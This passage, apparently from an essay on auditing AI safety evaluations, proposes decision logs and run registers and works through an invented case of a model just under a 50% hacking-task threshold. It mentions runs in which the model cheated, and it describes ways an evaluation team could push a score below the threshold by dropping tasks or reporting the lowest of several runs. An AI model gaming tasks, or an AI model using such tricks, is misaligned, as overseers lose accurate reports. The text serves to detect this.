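The terms of a review also affect what the public learns from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies shared non-public information. METR calls the terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. But companies could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR pointed out redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a company had left because it disliked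 the direction of the review, readers wouldn't have known it had taken part. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Companies also influence whether a review happens. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urged it to do so next time.

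## A decision log for a safety evaluation, with a worked example

An outside auditor can read only what an AI company has kept, and neither the American state laws nor the EU Code requires a full record of evaluators' decisions. The log proposed here would be such a record, but it is new and nobody has tried it yet. It borrows DataExplained's practice of asking for reasons during the work, the drug laboratories' rule that every result stays on file, and the accountants' rule that a stranger must be able to follow the records.

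The closest official guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators who adjust a prompt or setting to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, along with the settings they tried and discarded. That covers much of what an auditor would want to know about elicitation, but the guide doesn't tell evaluators to record who made each choice or which results that person had already seen. It is meant for outside testers who run existing automated tests, and it leaves agent evaluations, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results to other guidance.

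### Which choices to log

Evaluators make hundreds of small choices, and most don't need a log entry. A choice needs one if a competent colleague might have decided differently and the difference could change the reported score or the conclusion. Once anyone on the team has seen results, every change to the tasks, the scoring or the set of runs also needs an entry, because the results could have influenced it.

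The decision log doesn't need an entry for a token limit that the team never discussed, because the run log already records it. If someone doubles the limit halfway through the evaluation, that change needs an entry. The decision to stop improving a scaffold always needs one, because run logs don't record it. An assumption such as "no internet access" also needs an entry, with the name of whoever tested it.

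Each entry has seven fields: the time, the person or AI agent who decided, the options they considered, the one they chose, the reason, the results they had already seen, and the runs affected. If an agent decided, the entry also records the agent's exact version and who set it to work. Analysts may add entries late if they mark them as late. An outside party holds the log's fingerprints so that later changes can be detected.

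Of the log's fields, existing records most often lack the one for results already seen. Researchers using Vaccaro's registration template state once, before the main experiment, whether preliminary results shaped their hypotheses. With the log, analysts would record at every choice which results they had already seen. Evaluation software could fill in part of this field by recording when each person opened a score, though people would have to add what they had heard from colleagues.

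Staff should be free to write "default setting, no alternative considered". Most of the simulation experts apparently considered no alternatives, and people in that position may make some up if the form requires them to list rejected options.

### A register of every run

The team also keeps a register of every run of the model on the evaluation's tasks, including pilots, runs that crashed and runs that someone stopped. Each line gives the start time, the purpose, and whether the run counts towards the reported score. If it doesn't, the line cites the log entry that explains why. The team enters the purpose before the run starts.

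NAAIMES recommends similar tags for debugging, development and final runs. It also recommends that evaluators tune their prompts and settings on questions that don't count toward the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A register would show whether anyone had run the final questions early. But the split is hard to apply to a small test built by experts. With 40 tasks, it would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, and a score based on ten tasks has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

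The auditor compares the register with records that the evaluators can't edit, such as computing bills or server counts. Ning and colleagues' Discovery Certification Protocol includes a similar check. It uses ledgers anchored by an independent party and the model provider's records to detect missing runs and substituted models. A company that tests its own model is also the provider, so these records should come from a department that doesn't run evaluations.

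### Departures from the plan

Before the first run that counts, the team writes a plan that sets the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the faults that would justify excluding a task, and when to stop. The team then logs each departure from the plan, along with the score with and without the change.

A plan can include conditional rules. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if the model gets under 20% right in a pilot, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it gets over 90% right. A change that follows such a rule isn't a departure from the plan.

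Careful teams may still depart from their plans often. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation rules affect the rankings of prediction models, lists 147 amendments to its plan and records how the researchers verified each one. They also stopped four defective launches and rederived those results. A long list like this suggests thorough recording more than misconduct, but few readers will study 147 entries with equal care. An evaluation team should therefore mark the amendments it made after seeing results and those that changed the score.

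### Seventeen out of thirty-six

In this invented example, a company tests a model on 40 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. It has said that it will add safeguards if the model solves 50% or more. Its report states that the model solved 17 of 36 tasks, or 47.2%, and concludes that it falls short of the threshold. The runs started on Tuesday, and the log includes these two entries:

| Field | Entry 6 | Entry 31 |
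|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 10:20 | Thursday, 16:05 |
| Person or agent | M. Costa | T. Lind |
| Options considered | Count gamed runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out | Keep four suspect tasks, repair and rerun them, or exclude them |
| Choice | Count as failures | Exclude |
| Reason | Same rule as in our earlier evaluations | Test environment faulty |
| Results already seen | None | All 40 scores |
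| Runs affected | Any gamed run | Tasks 8, 15, 22 and 37 |

Three of the 36 runs were gamed, meaning that the model had cheated. The model had also solved three of the four excluded tasks. The auditor can therefore compute four branches:

| | Gamed runs count as failures | Gamed runs count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks excluded | 17 of 36 = 47.2% (reported) | 20 of 36 = 55.6% |
| Four tasks restored | 20 of 40 = 50.0% | 23 of 40 = 57.5% |

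Only the reported branch falls below the threshold. Excluding the gamed runs would give 51.5% if the four tasks were also excluded and 54.1% if they were kept.

The two entries deserve different treatment. The team kept a rule it already used for gamed runs, as METR did with Sol, so the auditor has little reason to suspect that choice. But the team excluded the four tasks on Thursday, when it already knew every score, and its plan did not provide for the exclusion.

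"Test environment faulty" is too vague to justify the exclusion. If someone left solution files where the model could find them, the three solves prove little, and the team was right to drop them. If a file the model needed was missing, the model solved three tasks despite an obstacle, and the fault is no reason to ignore those solves. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a fault of this second kind in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The instructions for one hacking task gave the wrong name for a file, and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. They suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults, which would justify discarding failures but not successes. In the example, dropping only the failed task would give 20 of 39, or 51.3%. Discarding only failures raises scores, which is the safer direction in a test for dangerous capabilities.

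The auditor should also have someone check the other 36 tasks for the same fault without knowing which ones the model solved. If this person found just two more faulty tasks, both of which the model had failed, excluding them too would raise the reported score to 17 of 34, or 50%.

Chance matters as much as any of these choices. The standard error of the reported score is √(0.472 × 0.528 / 36), or about 8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 64% and includes the scores from all four branches. Even if every decision was sound, the test was too small to establish whether the model's true score is above or below 50%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 625 tasks.

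The auditor may conclude that the verdict depended on excluding four tasks and that the team decided to exclude them after seeing the scores, but not that it did so to get below the threshold. The model had solved 20 of the 40 tasks under the planned rules, so four tasks picked at random would include at least three solved ones about 30% of the time. The same pattern in several evaluations would be much stronger evidence of intent. Meanwhile, without accusing anyone, she can ask the company to publish the score with and without the four tasks and to treat the threshold as reached until a larger test settles the question.

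### The lowest of five

The four branches all use runs that the auditor knows about, but missing runs can distort a result further. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and a team runs a 36-task evaluation five times but reports only the lowest score. One score has a standard error of 8.3 points, and the lowest of five independent scores averages about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. The reported score would therefore average about 40%.

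| Runs carried out | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one score is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 45% | 68% |
| 3 | 43% | 82% |
| 5 | 40% | 94% |
| 10 | 37% | Over 99% |

A team willing to run the evaluation five times could almost guarantee a score below the threshold.

The table assumes that the model has an even chance on every task in every run. Scores usually vary less between reruns of the same tasks, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. If the model had an even chance on only 18 of the 36 tasks, always solved 9 and never solved the other 9, the lowest of five scores would average about 43%. Mixed results on the same task are common in practice. When Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other did so in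 57%.

Discarding runs also wastes evidence. The register exists mainly so that an auditor can find the other four runs. She can then average all five scores, which reduces the standard error from 8.3 to 3.7 points if the runs are independent.

### Plans registered in advance

If a team publishes its plan before testing, an outsider can compare the plan with the report and may not need a log. Two reporting schemes already ask about such plans. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state what results would have overturned its conclusions, and whether the company registered these conditions beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public, time-stamped plan set the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks before the developers finished building the evaluation. Such a plan would have settled in advance whether to count the four faulty tasks.

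Registration works best when the data don't yet exist, but a team with access to a model can produce new data at any time. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary because researchers can search for a result so easily.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter method in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The team tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts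 and settings on 20 models. About 73% of the false results they found disappeared when they repeated the same procedure on the next model. In a test they had registered themselves, six of seven false results disappeared.

Chance could explain much of the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues report for the calorie question. The test used 100 pairs of days and counted a result as false if the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a false result due purely to luck would disappear in the next test about 69% of the time. A fresh test still protects readers from such flukes, but the 72.7% figure is weak evidence of whether a prompt that misleads one model will mislead the next.

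A safety team has to decide whether to release the current model, so it can't wait for the next one. But it can develop its procedure on older models and finalize it before receiving the current one. NAAIMES similarly defines registration for AI evaluations as approving the experiments and a draft report of results before the evaluators start setting up the model.

A log is useful even when the plan is good. A new model may need different prompts or tools to show its full ability, and nobody can foresee every fault in a test environment. A plan also can't show what the team did once testing began. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that registration can cause more stress and longer projects, although researchers who had used it generally recommended it. For a safety evaluation, the best arrangement is probably a short plan that covers the scoring rules, exclusions and stopping point,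 with a log of every departure from it.

### Reruns and interviews

With an independent rerun, unlike with a log, the auditor doesn't have to trust the company's account of its own work. She can choose her own tasks and scaffold, and may discover a dangerous ability that the company's evaluators didn't think to look for. If she can do only one check on whether a model is dangerous, she should probably choose a rerun.

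A rerun is less useful for explaining a result. If she copies the company's choices, she will tend to reproduce its mistakes. If she makes her own and gets a different score, she won't know which choice was responsible, or whether any was. The scores from two 36-task evaluations with different tasks would have to differ by about 23 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. And if her score happened to agree with the company's, she still wouldn't know that the company had discarded four other scores.

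Interviews are cheap, and they can bring out things that nobody would write down, such as a manager's remark over lunch. An interviewer can follow up a vague answer at once. But people forget their steps quickly, as the interviews with the fraud analysts showed. The log would give the interviewer something specific to ask about. In the example, she might ask T. Lind how the fault in the four tasks was found, and whether anyone had looked for it in the tasks the model failed.

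### Cost

A team close to a release may reasonably prefer to spend its time on more tests than on a decision log. Having to explain every decision probably led some analysts to drop out of Schweinsberg's study. NAAIMES treats the question of what evaluators with few resources should prioritize as open.

The time needed to keep the log depends mainly on the number of entries. Suppose five people spend two weeks on an evaluation and write 60 entries, at five minutes each. The entries take five hours in total, just over 1% of the team's working time. At the same pace, 147 entries would take about 12 hours. Reading the records takes longer, although *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that analysing run logs is far cheaper than running additional evaluations.

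A small team could start by identifying the decision its evaluation will inform. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's AI evaluation institute, which says evaluators should first establish which results would change the next step. If the threshold is 50% and a model solves 2 of 40 tasks, few scoring decisions could change the verdict, so a short log will do. If the model solves 17 of 36 tasks, nearly any scoring decision could change the verdict.

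### Box-ticking

People who have to fill in a form every day learn which answers are accepted. Every reason in the log may soon read "standard practice", and the company may then cite the complete log as proof of careful work. The company could be worse informed than before, because managers would assume someone had examined these choices.

Shorter logs reduce this risk, and so do spot checks. An auditor could pick ten entries at random and ask a competent outsider to repeat each decision using only the entry. An entry such as "test environment faulty" would fail, because the outsider couldn't tell which tasks to exclude. Some other fields are useful even when the stated reason is uninformative. For example, entry 31 would still show that someone excluded four tasks on Thursday after seeing every score.

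### Guarded entries

Staff who expect lawyers to read the log will write guardedly. A frank entry, such as "we are not sure this prompt brings out the model's full ability", could become evidence against the company in a lawsuit or in a case brought by New York's attorney general. The company's own lawyers might tell staff to write as little as possible. Asking staff for their reasons can also change what they decide.

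This objection is the hardest to answer. A company that kept no log would still have a written record, since investigators could search its emails, as they did at Deloitte. But people tend to write more freely in an email than in a log they know an auditor will read. A legislature could restrict the use of such logs in court, though this would somewhat disadvantage people the company had harmed. Without that protection, the auditor should expect the logged times, runs and scores to be more reliable than the reasons, and give them more weight.

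### Confidentiality

A log may contain secrets of both the company and its outside testers, as well as details that could help an attacker. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do particularly little to protect the secrets of the testers, whose questions lose their value if the company sees them.

Several groups have proposed ways to share only part of the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* separates what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider group only if there is high confidence that sharing it won't cause harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), favours openness about methods but accepts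 withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the public report.

A decision log is fairly easy to divide this way, because knowing when analysts made a choice and which results they had already seen doesn't help anyone plan an attack. In the example, the company could tell the public that it excluded four tasks after seeing the scores, and that the model would otherwise have scored 50.0%. The auditor would see the tasks and what was wrong with them. A company could still overuse the private tier, so the auditor should also be able to see how many entries it had withheld and give her opinion on whether that was justified.

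### Joint tests by government institutes

One way to test whether the log would help anyone explain a result is to have several teams evaluate the same model and keep logs, then see whether outsiders can use the logs to explain why the teams' scores differ. The nearest precedents are the joint testing exercises of the international network that became NAAIMES.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, held in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks and documented their choices of prompts and settings. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

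| Institute | GSM8K, share correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on the model's output length and the way the software extracted its final answer. After Singapore's correction, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

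The gap on SQuAD2.0, by contrast, came from differences in prompting. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. All three results are legitimate, but they measure slightly different things, so debugging couldn't remove the gap. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies and registering experiments in advance.

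A decision log might have sped up the search for the GSM8K error if someone had chosen the output limit deliberately. If the limit was a default that nobody noticed, only the run logs and code could have revealed it. The exercise was easier than an audit because the three teams met every week and wanted to find the cause.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a second, much larger exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages and included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts.

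#### The third exercise

In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues studied which choices matter when evaluators test agents. For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking tasks. They started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including changing the prompt or removing a tool, had no significant effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered most.

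One model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no additional successes because it spent the extra tokens unproductively. Analysts who relied only on the run logs could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model needed a larger budget.

These findings are too limited to justify leaving prompts and tools out of a log. The teams tried only two alternative prompts and two reduced sets of tools, and both models were too weak to solve many of the harder tasks. Changing one setting at a time can also miss choices that matter only in combination, as in case B of the earlier grid.

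In the statistical analysis, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate but did not affect Model F's. The list of key findings swaps the two models. Someone with the run logs could quickly check which version is right.

The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Human annotators and two AI judges marked every agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The judges disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient, for example when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

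The human annotators also differed in how they labelled doubtful cases. Some still chose "safe" or "unsafe", while others more often decided that neither label applied. Since different institutes labelled different languages, some of the apparent differences between languages may really be differences between annotators. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up that looked more closely at such disagreements.

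### Testing the log

These exercises mostly compared settings. The institutes recorded which prompt or limit they used, but apparently not when they chose it or what scores they had seen by then. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members agreed in 2025 that evaluators should communicate their "methods, choices, and justifications". A further exercise could test whether a decision log helps them do that.

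All ten members could evaluate the same model against the same threshold and with the same budget, each choosing its own tasks, scaffold and scoring rules. Five would keep a decision log and a register, and the other five only their usual records. They would have no contact with each other until all ten had submitted their results.

Readers who hadn't taken part would then receive the records of two teams with different scores and try to identify the choices that caused the difference. The organisers would switch those choices, rerun the evaluation and see how much of the gap disappeared. If readers with decision logs did no better than readers with run logs and reports, the decision log wouldn't be worth keeping for this purpose.

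The exercise could also measure what the logs omit. Two teams could agree to have their screens and meetings recorded so that the organisers could count the decisions missing from their logs. The organisers could secretly ask another team to run its evaluation five times and report only the lowest score, to see whether auditors would find the other four runs in the computing records.

Ten teams are too few to show whether keeping a log changes the scores themselves. The three SQuAD2.0 scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the new scores varied as much, the difference between the two five-team averages would have a standard error of about 3 points, so an effect smaller than about 6 points could easily go undetected.

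The institutes would also be under less pressure than a company's staff, since none of them would lose money if the model reached the threshold. A test with more at stake could use an evaluation that institutes are carrying out anyway. In July 2026, for example, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. A log kept during such an evaluation would show how evaluators record their choices when other people are waiting for the verdict.
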